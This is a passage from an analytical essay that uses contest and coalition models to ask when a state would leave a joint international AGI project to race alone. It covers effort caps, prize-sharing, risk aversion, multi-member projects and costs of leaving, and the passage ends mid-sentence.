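When G and L are zero, the threshold capability ratio k for leaving an equal split falls from 2.41 at r = 1 to about 2.12 at r = 1.5 and exactly 2 at r = 2, then stays there however decisive the contest becomes. Over the entire range from a near coin toss to certainty, the threshold falls only from 2.72 to 2.

In an all-pay contest, a state with share s should leave if k is greater than 1/(1 − s). The table gives this threshold for particular shares.

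| Stronger state's share | Leaves at r = 1 if k is above | At r = 1.5 | At r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 2.41 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 3.44 | 2.65 | 2.50 |
| 70% | 5.12 | 3.53 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 8.47 | 5.29 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 18.5 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

If the stronger state holds at least half of the project, a more decisive contest makes it more willing to leave, and the effect is large when the split is lopsided. A state with 90% of the project and 12 times its partner's capability should stay in the project when r = 1 and leave when r = 2.

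For a one-third share, the order is reversed. A member might have this share if it joined as the junior partner and then overtook the other. It should leave at k = 1.37 if r = 1, but only at k = 1.5 in an all-pay contest, where the larger effort wins for certain. At k = 1.4, its solo program would be worth 0.34 of the prize spread at r = 1 and 0.29 in an all-pay contest. When the share is this small, even a slight lead justifies leaving, but two nearly equal states in a very decisive race spend most of the prize on beating each other. The two thresholds are equal at a share of about 38%, and the reversal applies to any smaller share. As r increases from 1, the threshold for a one-third share rises to a peak of about 1.59 at r = 1.5, then falls back to 1.5.

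The weaker state is much easier to keep in the project. Once r reaches the limit for predictable efforts, its solo program is worth only L, so any positive share of the prize spread is enough. At r = 0.5, a weaker state facing k = 3 needs 25%. If the members know that k is 3 and that r is at least 0.5, but not how far above, the stronger state needs at least 66.7% to stay in the all-pay case and can take at most 75% if the weaker state is to stay at r = 0.5. When k is above about 4.9, no fixed share would keep both states in the project at every r from 0.5 upwards.

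The result also changes in the example with W = 100, L = 10 and G = 10. When each state spent a fixed 15, a 52% share was too small to keep the stronger state in the project at r = 2. When both choose their efforts rationally, the stronger state's solo payoff is 55 instead of 67 and it needs only 46%, so a 52% share would keep it in. A government that recognized how decisive the race was but assumed that its rival would spend the same as before would leave by mistake.

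Overrating one's own capability also becomes more dangerous. Suppose a state with a 60% share has k = 2 but believes k = 3. At r = 1 it would value its solo program at 0.56 and stay. In an all-pay contest it would value the program at 0.67 and leave, although the program is worth only 0.5.

### What a cap on effort does

So far each state could spend as much as it liked. Che and Gale study two lobbyists competing for a political prize that goes to the bigger spender, and then cap what each can spend. Their lobbyists value the prize differently, so when the model is applied to states that differ in capability, the cap applies to effective effort.

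With D = 90 and k = 2, a cap on effort of 90 or more changes nothing, since the weaker state would never exert more than 90. A cap between 45 and 90 changes how the states randomise but not their chances of winning or their payoffs. If the cap is below 45, which is half the prize spread, both states exert effort equal to the cap, tie, and win half the time each. The stronger state can no longer deter its rival by threatening to exert more effort, so the rival always competes.

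With a cap of 30, the weaker state spends 30 and the stronger one 15. Their solo payoffs are 25 and 40, compared with 10 and 55 without a cap. For any cap below D/2, written m, the net contest values are

- stronger state: 1/2 − m/(kD)
- weaker state: 1/2 − m/D

Each state needs less than half of the project to stay, whatever k is. An equal split would therefore survive even if one state were ten times as capable as the other, because under such a cap the extra capability only saves that state money. The cap does make unequal splits harder to sustain. Without one, any positive share would keep the weaker state in the project, but it needs almost 17% with a cap of 30 and 39% with a cap of 10.

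A loose cap on spending can make a race more wasteful. Without a cap, the two states in the example together spend 45 on average. With a cap of 40, they spend 20 and 40, a total of 60. Che and Gale conclude that limits on political contributions may increase total contributions, and they suggest that limits on research spending could likewise increase total spending and bring innovation sooner. If governments used a cap to slow an AGI race, setting it only slightly too high could speed the race up.

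Che and Gale also apply their result to contestants with limited resources. In an AI race, the limit could come from a shortage of advanced chips or electric power, or from a treaty, like the ceiling on training runs in Forethought's draft. Whether such a limit works like Che and Gale's cap depends on the source of the stronger state's advantage. If it gets chips or power more cheaply but uses them no better, a limit on computing caps effective effort, and the lead stops mattering. If it has better algorithms, the same limit leaves its lead intact. Suppose each state can use at most 30 units of computing and the stronger one gets twice as much out of each unit. It can guarantee victory with slightly more than 15 units, because its rival can't go above 30. Its net contest value is then about 0.83, compared with 0.5 without the limit, so an equal chip limit would give it a stronger reason to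 leave.

A shortage might also affect only the state that leaves, for example if the other members carried out a threat to withhold chip-making machines. If this capped the stronger state's effective effort at 30, its rival could win for certain by spending slightly more than 30 and would keep almost 60. The stronger state, with k = 2, would get only L from its solo program. In an all-pay contest, any cap below 90 has this effect, because the rival can always win by going slightly higher. In a less decisive contest, the stronger state would keep some chance of winning, and the threat would be weaker.

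## Theory: how the gap between winning and losing changes the choice

Most of the thresholds so far are for the case where L and the cooperation gain, G, are zero. The size of the prize spread, D, then makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both the solo payoff and the value of the share. The size of D does matter when there is a cooperation gain.

### When the share is equal

A state with half of the joint project receives half of W + L + G, which equals L + D/2 + G/2. Its solo payoff is L + uD. L appears in both and drops out, so the state should leave if

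D(u − 1/2) > G/2

The left side is what the state gets from the contest beyond half of the prize spread. The right side is its half of the cooperation gain, which it gives up by leaving. The net contest value, u, depends on capability and decisiveness but not on the prize spread, D, because states raise their effort in proportion to the spread when they are free to spend.

With k = 3 and r = 1, u is 0.5625. If G = 10, the condition becomes 0.0625D > 5, so leaving is better once D exceeds 80. In an all-pay contest u is 2/3, and leaving is better once D exceeds 30. With k = 2 and r = 1, u is only 0.444, and a larger spread increases the state's gain from staying, from 10 when D = 90 to 55 when D = 900. A larger spread therefore strengthens the case for leaving when u is above 0.5 and for staying when u is below 0.5.

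It also reduces the weight of the cooperation gain. The next table shows how capable a state must be to leave an equal split when G = 10.

| Prize spread (D) | Leaves at r = 1 if k is above | Leaves in an all-pay contest if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.45 | 3.00 |
| 90 | 2.93 | 2.25 |
| 300 | 2.56 | 2.07 |
| 900 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| Without limit | 2.41 | 2.00 |

If the project is so bureaucratic or leaky that G is negative, a small spread can be the reason to leave. With G = −10, k = 2 and r = 1, the state should leave if D is below 90 and stay if it is above. The losses from racing grow with the spread, and above 90 they outweigh the harm from the project's bureaucracy or leaks.

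These results assume that spending can grow with the prize. Suppose a shortage of chips limits each state to spending 15. At k = 2 and r = 1, both would spend the full 15 at any D above 67.5. The stronger state would still win two times in three, but a bigger prize would no longer make the race more expensive. With L = 10 and G = 10, the stronger state should leave an equal split once D exceeds 120, whereas without the shortage it would stay at any D. The result for k = 2 is therefore less secure, since chips and electricity may well be scarce in an AGI race.

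The other assumption, that G stays at 10 while D grows, is open to some doubt. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, which corresponds to D. Each also has a stake, corresponding to L, that it keeps whoever wins, provided no catastrophe occurs. The probability of catastrophe is 49% when the prize equals the stake, 75% when it is three times the stake and 81% when it is nine times, because the laboratories shift more of their computing to research as the prize grows. The levels mean little, since the 75% is a baseline assumption, but a bigger prize would plausibly make states hurry too.

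Loss of control over AI would lower W and L together. If the extra danger of a race lowers each state's payoff by 5 and the joint project avoids it, D stays the same and G rises by 10. If G grows in proportion to D, the decision to leave depends on the ratio of G to D, not on any particular spread. At k = 3, the stronger state gains by leaving an equal split if G is less than 12.5% of D at r = 1, or less than a third of D in an all-pay contest.

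### When the share is unequal

In the general condition for leaving, L + uD > s(W + L + G), replacing W with L + D and collecting terms gives

(u − s)D > (2s − 1)L + sG

The term on the left is the prize spread multiplied by the difference between the state's net return from the contest and its promised return from the project, both expressed as fractions of the spread. The last term, sG, is the state's share of the cooperation gain.

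The term with L arises because staying changes how much of L a state receives. Outside the project, each state can count on L. Inside, the members pool two amounts of L, and a member with share s receives 2sL. By staying, a member with more than half of the project gets part of its partner's L, and one with less than half gives up part of its own. For example, a state with k = 3 and a 60% share in an all-pay contest should leave if D exceeds 90 when L = 0, but only if D exceeds 120 when L = 10.

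For a member with a small share, a high L can make leaving worthwhile even if the member nets a smaller fraction of the prize spread from the contest than its share of the project. With r = 1, W = 100, L = 40 and G = 10, a state with k = 1.5 and a 40% share nets only 36% of the spread. It still does better by leaving, because its solo payoff is 61.6 and its share of the project is worth 60. If W were 240 instead, the solo payoff would be 112 and the share would be worth 116, so the state would stay.

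### Winning more or losing worse

D grows if winning becomes worth more or if losing becomes worse. With an equal share and a fixed G, the two changes have the same effect. Otherwise they can lead to opposite decisions. The table shows a state with a 60% share and k = 3 in an all-pay contest. The first row has W = 100 and L = 10, and every later row has a spread of 100.

| Change | Cooperation gain (G) | Project's value | 60% share | Solo payoff | Decision |
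|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 120 | 72 | 70 | Stay |
| W rises to 110, G unchanged | 10 | 130 | 78 | 76.7 | Stay |
| L falls to 0, G unchanged | 10 | 110 | 66 | 66.7 | Leave |
| W rises to 110, project's value unchanged | 0 | 120 | 72 | 76.7 | Leave |
| L falls to 0, project's value unchanged | 20 | 120 | 72 | 66.7 | Stay |

With G fixed, a rise of 1 in W changes the advantage of leaving by u − s, and a fall of 1 in L changes it by u + s − 1. Here these changes are 0.067 and 0.267, so lowering L increases this state's advantage from leaving four times as much as raising W by the same amount. At r = 1, where u is 0.5625, the two changes have opposite signs, so a higher W favours staying and a lower L favours leaving.

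The surprising result that a state is readier to race when losing becomes worse comes from holding G fixed. With G fixed, the joint project loses value whenever L falls, and a member with 60% of the project bears 60% of that loss. Holding G fixed is right if the damage would happen anyway, for instance if AGI ruined one country's industries no matter who controlled it. But if losing is worse because the winner could dominate the loser, a joint project avoids that harm. Its value stays at 120, G rises to 20, and the state has more reason to stay.

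The effect of a higher W also depends on whether the joint project gains, so a government's claim that the stakes have risen does not by itself justify leaving or staying. The project gains if AGI turns out to be more useful in general. If winning is worth more only because of the power it gives over the rival, the project gains nothing and leaving becomes more attractive.

### Sharing the prize outside the project

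Rivals can also narrow the spread without building anything together, by agreeing that the winner will pay the loser part of the prize. The best-known version is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI developers who adopt it promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how much sharing would remove the incentive to deploy AGI first. The model has two equally capable, risk-neutral states. One of them, the leader, deploys an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader gets (1 − S)V and the follower SV. Otherwise both suffer a ruin that costs each of them C. (Tan writes D for this cost, which has nothing to do with the prize spread.) The payoffs are

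- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)C

The leader and the follower face the same expected cost of ruin, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between the two roles. A state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π]. If I = 10, C = 100, π = 0.8 and there is no sharing, each state wants to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5, although the leader expects a loss unless V exceeds 37.5. At V = 30, for example, the leader expects −6 and the follower expects −20. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region".

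Sharing raises the value at which a state wants to go first. Deployment benefits the two states together only if V exceeds 62.5, and the follower's share that brings the private threshold up to that level is

S* = (1 − π)C / [I + 2(1 − π)C]

In the example, S* is 40%. With equal sharing, the threshold becomes infinite, because nobody would pay I to get the same half as the follower. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the condition for the suicide region to exist. Rearranging that condition shows that the region disappears exactly when S reaches S*.

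The result carries over only partly to a decision to leave. Tan's states are equals, and equals have no reason to leave an equal split with a positive G, since u is at most 1/2 for both. The danger comes from unequal states, and sharing affects them in opposite ways. If the loser receives a fraction S of the prize spread, the solo payoff becomes

L + [u + S(1 − 2u)]D

Sharing lowers this payoff if u is above 1/2 and raises it if u is below 1/2. The next table shows both states in an all-pay contest with k = 3, W = 100, L = 10 and G = 10.

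| Loser's part of the spread (S) | Remaining spread | Solo payoff, stronger state | Solo payoff, weaker state | Shares for the stronger state that keep both in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 58% to 92% |
| 20% | 54 | 64 | 28 | 53% to 77% |
| 33.3% | 30 | 60 | 40 | 50% to 67% |
| 40% | 18 | 58 | 46 | 48% to 62% |
| 50% | 0 | 55 | 55 | 46% to 54% |

Tan's remedy works for a stronger state with an equal share. The state would leave if there were no sharing, but it stays once the loser receives a third of the spread. This result depends on G. If G were zero, the state would leave under anything short of equal sharing, because sharing would shrink the advantage of leaving without reversing it.

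Sharing makes leaving more attractive to the weaker state. Suppose that state has 20% of the project, worth 24. Without sharing, it stays, because a race would bring it 10. If the loser of a race received 20% of the spread, a race would bring it 28, and it would leave. Sharing makes a race less wasteful, and avoiding that waste is much of the reason states stay in an unequal project. Forethought's draft treaty avoids part of the problem, because a state that left to race would not get the payments that other outsiders receive.

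*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) comes closer to the question of exit, because it examines whether firms that have signed a windfall clause would want to withdraw once they learn how capable each firm is. Under the clause, the winner donates a fixed part of its profits to causes that all the firms value to some degree. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the firms take more care over safety. The clause applies only if every firm signs, so a single withdrawal brings back the original race.

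Suppose the leading firm would run a 40% risk of disaster without the clause and none with it. If it must donate all its profits but values each donated dollar at 70 cents, staying is worth 0.7 of the prize to it and withdrawing is worth 0.6. The safety gained by cooperating outweighs the loss from donating. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely wish to withdraw.

Their own assumptions suggest that this finding does not hold for strong leaders. A firm far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains no safety from it and loses part of its profits. In the two-firm example they treat as typical, the leader is this far ahead about 56% of the time under the assumed distribution of capabilities. A clear lead also tempts a state to leave a joint project, so the finding is little reassurance about the members most likely to leave.

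Kapelko objects that prize-sharing needs an outside authority that can force the winner to pay, and no such authority exists above states. A state that had abandoned one agreement in order to race would have to honour another after winning. If risk-neutral states see only an even chance that the winner will pay a promised 40%, they will act as if the promise were 20%. An equal share would then not be enough to keep the stronger state in the table from leaving.

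### States that dislike gambles

A risk-averse state values a solo program below its expected payoff, and the discount grows with D. Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, notes that the variance of the outcome, a standard measure of risk, is p(1 − p) times the square of the prize. A simple way to include risk aversion is to subtract a multiple of this variance. A state with an equal share should then leave if

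(u − 1/2)D − a·p(1 − p)D² > G/2

where a measures how much the state dislikes risk. Doubling D doubles the expected gain from leaving but quadruples the discount.

When r = 1, the expected gain from leaving is so small that even slight caution can cancel it. Suppose k = 3, G = 10 and a state would give up 2 to avoid a coin toss between 0 and 100 (a = 0.0008). It should leave only if D is between about 108 and 309, whereas a risk-neutral state would leave at any D above 80. If the state would give up more than about 2.6 to avoid the coin toss, it should not leave at any D.

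The formula overstates the effect of risk for very large gambles, because it can value a gamble below its worst outcome, which no state would do. It also treats the joint project as safe. If the project's outcome is uncertain, a member's share is a gamble too, and only the additional risk of racing counts against leaving.

In an all-pay contest, the stronger state can guarantee victory, so risk aversion leaves the threshold at 30. It therefore widens the gap between the thresholds for moderately and extremely decisive contests.

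These figures also assume that caution doesn't change how much the states spend, but it might. Sahm describes two opposing effects. A state loses what it spends whether or not it wins, so a cautious state may spend less, but spending also reduces the chance of losing, so it may spend more. At even odds, a small change in the odds leaves the variance unchanged, so a state that cared only about the average and variance of its payoff would spend as much as a risk-neutral rival.

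Prudence usually decides the matter. A prudent state dislikes a given gamble more when it is poorer, and because spending makes it poorer, it spends less. Sahm shows that, in a wide range of contests, the side that is both more risk-averse and more prudent spends less and wins less often. Such a state therefore has two reasons to stay in the project, since it dislikes the gamble and is less likely to win.

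If both states are cautious, they may spend less on the race, which would partly offset the discount. *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) finds that contestants who feel losses more strongly than gains also spend a significantly smaller part of the prize. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2012) shows that risk aversion can produce several equilibria in the same contest, in which case k and r no longer determine a single value for the solo program.

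Risk aversion creates another difficulty for prize-sharing, because making the race safer can lead a state to leave. Suppose again that k = 3, r = 1 and G = 10, with an equal share, and let D be 400. The state that would give up 2 to avoid the coin toss stays because the race is too risky. If the rivals agree that the loser will receive a quarter of the spread, the remaining spread is 200. The race is then safe enough for this state to leave, even though the agreement also reduces what it expects to win.

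## Theory: projects with more than two members

A two-member project ends when one member leaves, but if one of nine members leaves, the other eight can continue together, split up and race each other, or stay together only loosely. Their reaction can change the value of a solo program more than any plausible change in decisiveness would.

The Intelsat for AGI proposal has nine founders. This example also has nine states, but they are equally capable and each has an 11.1% share. L and G are again zero at first. With r = 1, if one state leaves and the other eight race against it as a single rival of equal capability, it nets 25% of the prize spread, D, and should leave. If the eight split up and also race each other, it nets 1.2% of D and should stay.

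### What the others do after one member leaves

The 25% comes from the two-state formulas. Each of two equal sides wins half the time and spends rD/4, so the leaver's net contest value is

u = 1/2 − r/4 = (2 − r)/4

This value doesn't depend on the number of members, n, but an equal share does, since it is 1/n. Leaving therefore pays if

n > 4/(2 − r)

At r = 0.5, a member gains by leaving if the project has at least three members. At r = 1 it must have more than 4, and at r = 1.5 more than 8. From r = 2 upwards, no member gains by leaving, because two equal sides then spend the whole prize on beating each other. With nine members and r = 1, the leaver gains 14% of D, while each of the remaining eight drops from 11.1% to 3.1%.

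If the project breaks up entirely, the leaver becomes one of n equal contestants. At r = 1, each contestant wins with probability 1/n and spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize spread, so its expected net gain is 1/n² of the spread. This is less than a share of 1/n, so a member with an equal share should never leave if it expects the project to break up entirely.

Treating eight states as no more capable than one may seem odd, since they would have the researchers, chips and algorithms of eight countries. If their productivities add up, each unit of their spending produces n − 1 times as much effective effort as a unit of the leaver's. The leaver is then the weaker side in a two-sided contest with k = n − 1, and at r = 1 it again gets only 1/n² of D. But the others keep (n − 1)/n² each, which with nine members is 9.9% of D, compared with 1.2% after a break-up. Staying united deters an equal member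 just as well as breaking up would and leaves the others far better off, so a potential leaver has more reason to expect it.

The remaining members can deter a member from leaving even if their productivity doesn't fully add up. At r = 1, leaving is worthwhile only if they are together less than √n − 1 times as productive as the leaver. In a project with nine members, the other eight therefore need to be only twice as productive as the leaver. Their unity is a weaker deterrent when the contest is less decisive. At r = 0.5, a lone state nets 16.5% of D even against eight whose productivity fully adds up, so it should leave.

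For a member that is stronger than the rest, the two reactions are no longer equivalent. Let k now be its capability relative to each of the others. At r = 1 it should give up an equal share if

- the others break up and k is above 1 + √n/(n − 1)
- the others stay united, their productivity adds up, and k is above 1 + √n

With two members, both thresholds are 2.41, as before. With nine, the threshold is 1.375 if the remaining members break up after an exit and 4 if they stay united. A state twice as capable as each of its eight partners would net 28% of D by leaving if the partners then broke up, and 4% if they stayed united. An equal split among many members is therefore fragile if the project would fall apart after an exit, because a lead of less than 40% is then enough to justify leaving.

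### Rising costs of effort and the fear of further exits

Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran ask why rivals fight when they could all agree to share, in *When does universal peace prevail?* (working paper 2002, journal version 2006). In their main model, identical players form groups, and each player then chooses its own effort. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort (the Tullock formula with r = 1), and the winning group's members divide a fixed prize equally.

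The cost of effort rises with its square, so quadrupling spending only doubles effort. For a lone contestant, this has the same effect as constant costs with r = 0.5. The formula (2 − r)/4 then gives 3/8, which is what a lone leaver nets in their model.

As in the two-member case, a project that includes every state is efficient because it avoids the losses from a contest. The table shows each state's payoff as a fraction of the prize.

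| Members | Share of the full project | Lone leaver, others together | Each of the others | Everyone separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.153 | 0.156 |

The leaver gets 3/8 however many others there are, because the others make the same total effort whatever the size of their group. A bigger group can spread its effort over more members, which makes each unit of effort less burdensome. But each member would also receive a smaller part of the prize and so contributes less, which cancels the first effect.

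A member gains by seceding only if it expects no further secessions. When the project breaks into groups of equal size, including groups of one, each member expects the same part of the prize as in the full project but also has to spend resources on a contest.

To find out which expectation is reasonable, Bloch and colleagues let the players form groups one after another. A player proposes a group that includes itself. If everyone it invited accepts, the group forms and a player outside it makes the next proposal. If someone refuses, that player makes a counteroffer. Every player anticipates what later players will do. If one of three states leaves, the other two would get 0.219 each by staying together and 0.222 each by separating, so they separate. The leaver then gets 0.222 instead of the 0.375 it would get if they stayed together, which is less than its third of the project. Foreseeing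 this, the first state proposes a project of all three. Bloch and colleagues prove that the full project is the only equilibrium for any number of players.

This result is reassuring, but it depends on the two remaining states preferring to separate, which they do by only about 0.35% of the prize. If staying together had even a slight advantage, because data centres are awkward to divide, for example, they would stay together, and leaving them would benefit the state that left.

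The result also depends on the remaining members choosing their efforts separately. If they coordinate, they put in more effort, and the leaver's payoff falls to 0.29 in a project of three and to exactly its share of 0.25 in a project of four. A member then gains by leaving only if the project has at least five members. Coordination is equivalent to the case of added productivity at r = 0.5, because a group that spreads its effort evenly over m members gets as much from its spending as a state m times as capable.

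Coordination also makes staying together more attractive to the remaining members. In a project of five, the leaver would net 0.222, more than its share of 0.2. By the working paper's payoff formula, each of the remaining four would get 0.139 if they stay together and 0.12 if they all separate, so they would not carry out a threat to break up. With three members, the same formula gives the remaining two 0.232 each, although the paper's table lists 0.21, apparently by mistake. Bloch and colleagues solved the sequential game only for members who choose their efforts separately, so their proof doesn't cover a well-coordinated project with five or more members.

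The members of an AGI project might also disagree about what to do with it. Bloch and colleagues model this as a contest over a policy, with the players' favourite policies spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A project that includes everyone adopts the midpoint. With three players, a player at either end of the line loses 0.50 by accepting this compromise. If that player leaves and the other two stay together but choose their efforts separately, its expected loss, including effort, is 0.49. The loss is 0.55 if the other two coordinate their efforts, and 0.59 if all three separate. Leaving therefore gains this player about 0.01 at best, and it never gains if the others coordinate, however many members the project has.

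The paper assumes that members can't pay each other to stay and can leave only one at a time. It acknowledges both restrictions, and both matter for a joint AGI project. Side payments would help prevent individual exits, and the smaller founders in Forethought's proposal could leave together to build an "Airbus for AGI".

The two-sided formulas give some idea of when leaving as a bloc would benefit its members. If a bloc of b states and the rest of the project are equally capable, the bloc nets 25% of D at r = 1, and each of its members nets 25% divided by b. That beats an equal share if the bloc contains less than a quarter of the members. Two states out of nine would gain by leaving together, with 12.5% each, but three would get only 8.3% each. If each side's productivity is the sum of its members' productivity, each member of the bloc nets b/n², which is always less than 1/n, so no bloc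 gains. No bloc gains in an all-pay contest either. Nor does a single large member whose share is proportional to its capability, because a state as capable as five others faces the same choice as a bloc of five.

### When a prize is worth less to a larger group

In the models so far, the winners divide a prize of fixed size. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés 2007) lets the prize lose value as the winning group grows. This could happen because the winners fight over it or overuse a common resource. An advantage in weapons might also lose value this way, since it's worth less to each state the more states have it.

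In the version with explicit formulas, each member of a winning group of m receives V/m^ρ, where ρ measures rivalry inside the group. At ρ = 1, the members divide a fixed prize, V. At ρ = 2, the group's total prize falls to V/m. This is the result if the winners hold another contest among themselves with r = 1. With V = 100 and ρ = 1.5, a full project of five members is worth about 45 in total. Strong rivalry corresponds to a negative G in the condition for leaving.

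In this model, effort has a constant cost, and each member chooses their own effort. A large group may then not compete at all, because each member has too little to win. If the remaining members stay together after an exit, someone always wants to leave, and the only stable outcome is a contest of all against all. If an exit makes the whole group collapse, the full project is stable as long as ρ is below 2.

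Sánchez-Pagés also applies the sequential game to this model. His example with five members and ρ = 1.5 gives the following payoffs:

| Outcome | Leaver | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Full project | 9 | 9 |
| One leaves, the others stay together | 79 | 1.1 |
| Everyone separate | 4 | 4 |

A state would leave immediately if it expected the other four to stay together. But once it left, the four would do better by separating, which would reduce the leaver's payoff to 4, so it should stay. The full project survives in this example even though its members' total payoff is far lower than the total when one state competes against the other four together. Above ρ = 2, every state competes alone. At exactly 2, the full project and a contest in which every state competes alone are both equilibria.

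At ρ = 1, where the prize only has to be divided, the sequential game ends with one state against all the others. This is the opposite of what Bloch and colleagues found, and the reason is again a small margin. With constant costs, the remaining members get 1/n² each whether they stay together or separate, so staying together is one of their best choices. In a project of five, the leaver nets 64% of the prize if the others stay together and 4% if they separate. Most of what a government could gain by leaving would therefore depend on a choice that might matter little to its former partners.

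### The alliance puzzle

The 64% is far above the 25% that a leaver gets against a single equal rival, because four states that stay together but decide separately are a weaker opponent than one state.

In simple contest models, states gain little or nothing by forming an alliance, yet alliances are common. Economists call this the alliance puzzle. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, describe two disadvantages of allying. Each member is tempted to free-ride on the others' effort and still share in the winnings. And if the members will fight each other over the prize after beating the outsider, victory is worth less to them. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, found that when three players expect such a second fight, no two of them would want to ally. This held both when the players differed in strength and when some had closer interests than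 others.

The two-state formulas show how large the disadvantage can be. Three equal states that compete separately at r = 1 each net 11.1% of the prize spread D. If two of them ally but will fight each other after winning, each can expect to net only a quarter of D from a victory, so neither will spend much to win. The outsider then wins 80% of the time and nets 64% of D, while each ally nets 3%. If the allies can commit to an equal division but still choose their efforts separately, each nets 11.1%, the same as if they had competed alone. They gain only if they also choose their effort jointly, in which case each nets 12.5%.

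A project could thus stay together in name only, with a common treaty and budget but no agreement on who pays for the race or who controls the result. The table compares how a leaver would fare against such a project with how it would fare in the earlier cases, for nine equal members at r = 1. An equal share is worth 11.1%.

| What the other eight do | Leaver nets (% of D) | Each of the others nets (% of D) |
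|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Act as one, productivity adds up | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Act as one, no more capable than the leaver | 25 | 3.1 |
| Divide the prize equally, productivity adds up, but choose efforts separately | 25 | 5.9 |
| Divide the prize equally, but neither add up productivity nor coordinate effort | 79 | 1.2 |
| As in the previous row, but fight over the prize after winning | 97 | 0.02 |

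Free-riding among the other eight members is enough to raise the leaver's chance of winning the prize from 1.2% to 25%, even when they get the full benefit of combining their capabilities. Without that benefit, the leaver's chance is 97%. But the leaver shouldn't count on this, because eight states that expected to fight each other later would do about sixty times better by separating at once, which would reduce the leaver's chance to 1.2%. The leaver has its best chance when the project is too divided to race effectively but can't break up quickly. This could plausibly happen if the race lasted months and dissolving a treaty took years.

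Complementary efforts are one thing that could make the remaining members a more serious opponent. Konishi and Pan show that alliances form if members' efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each member's contribution raises the value of the others'. Members who are free to join any alliance then settle into two of similar size, and all of them do better than they would without alliances. If complementarity is weak, members act alone. The chip industry seems to fit the moderate or strong case, because the machines, the chips and the models come from different countries. A state that left would also lose its partners' contributions, so its capability in the project would be a poor guide to its capability outside.

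Konrad and Kovenock (2009) argue in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* that intermediate budget limits can also favour alliances, despite free-riding and the danger of a later fight. A chip shortage that kept each state from racing at full strength might therefore strengthen the remaining project against a single leaver.

*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004) models groups that compete with each other while their members also compete internally, and finds that members put less effort into the internal struggle when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. A higher r would then reduce a leaver's prospects both by raising the effort that an even race takes and by making the remaining members more cohesive.

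One benefit of free-riding is that it tends to make the conflict less severe, because the allies spend less (Garfinkel 2004, *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*). In the table's row with an equal division but no coordination, all nine states together spend only 11% of D, compared with 50% when the eight act as one equally capable rival. The models may exaggerate this effect, since *Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath) found far milder free-riding in laboratory alliances than theory predicts.

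### Adding a cost of leaving

A project that can't rely on its members' unity could make exit expensive instead. Let c be the cost that a state bears if it leaves, whether it wins or loses the race. The cost could be a fine, lost trade or a damaged reputation. With n equal members and equal shares, a state should leave if

D(u − 1/n) > G/n + c

L drops out, as it did for two members. The last two terms reduce a member's incentive to leave. The cooperation gain reduces it less in a large project, because a member that leaves gives up only its own part of G. If G = 10, a member of a two-member project gives up 5, while a member of a nine-member project gives up about 1.1.

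Take nine members again, with D = 90 and G = 0, and suppose that the other eight act as one rival no more capable than the leaver. An equal share is worth 10 more than L. At r = 1 the solo program is worth 22.5 more than L, so c has to be at least 12.5 to keep everyone in. With G = 10 it has to be about 11.4. The necessary cost is much higher at low decisiveness, and it disappears when the contest is highly decisive:

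| Decisiveness (r) | Solo payoff above L | Cost of leaving needed when G = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.75 | 23.75 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the remaining members can act together. If they divide the prize equally but neither combine their capabilities nor coordinate their effort, the leaver nets 71 at r = 1 and the necessary cost rises to 61. A project whose members can't act together would therefore need the harshest penalties, and would probably have the most trouble imposing them.

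A penalty may also be hard to enforce against a state that has won. Exclusion from AI-related trade, as in Forethought's draft treaty, would hurt much less if the excluded state were the only one with AGI. If the penalty falls only on a leaver that loses, it has to be about 28 instead of 12.5 at r = 1. It has to more than double because the leaver would face it less than half the time. With more to lose, the leaver would race harder, spending about 29 instead of 22.5 and winning 57% of the time.

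The climate model of Grabisch and colleagues also includes a cost of leaving. In their example with four countries, three suffer from pollution and the fourth does not. Without a cost of leaving, only agreements between two countries are stable. The fourth country gets 3.08 in an agreement of all four and 4.50 outside it, so it leaves unless leaving costs at least 1.42. At that cost, no other country wants to leave either, so the full agreement is stable.

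But a stable agreement may never form. In Grabisch and colleagues' model, countries join one at a time, starting from no agreement. Even with the higher cost of leaving, the process reaches the full agreement only about 19% of the time. Otherwise it stops at two countries, because a cost of leaving keeps members in but gives other countries no reason to join.

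## Published models of AGI races and what they imply for leaving

In the standard contest models, effort is money that neither side gets back. In most published models of an AGI race, a state instead races by neglecting safety, and an accident hurts the loser as much as the winner. A state that leaves a joint project therefore puts its partner at risk as well as itself.

The models below cover racing or breaking an agreement to hold back. None of them assigns a value to a fixed share in a joint project. The thresholds for leaving come from substituting the models' formulas into the exit condition and do not appear in the original papers.

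### The difference form

Several of the models use the difference form of contest, which Hirshleifer proposed as an alternative to the ratio form. The odds depend on the gap between the two sides' performance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a version that gives

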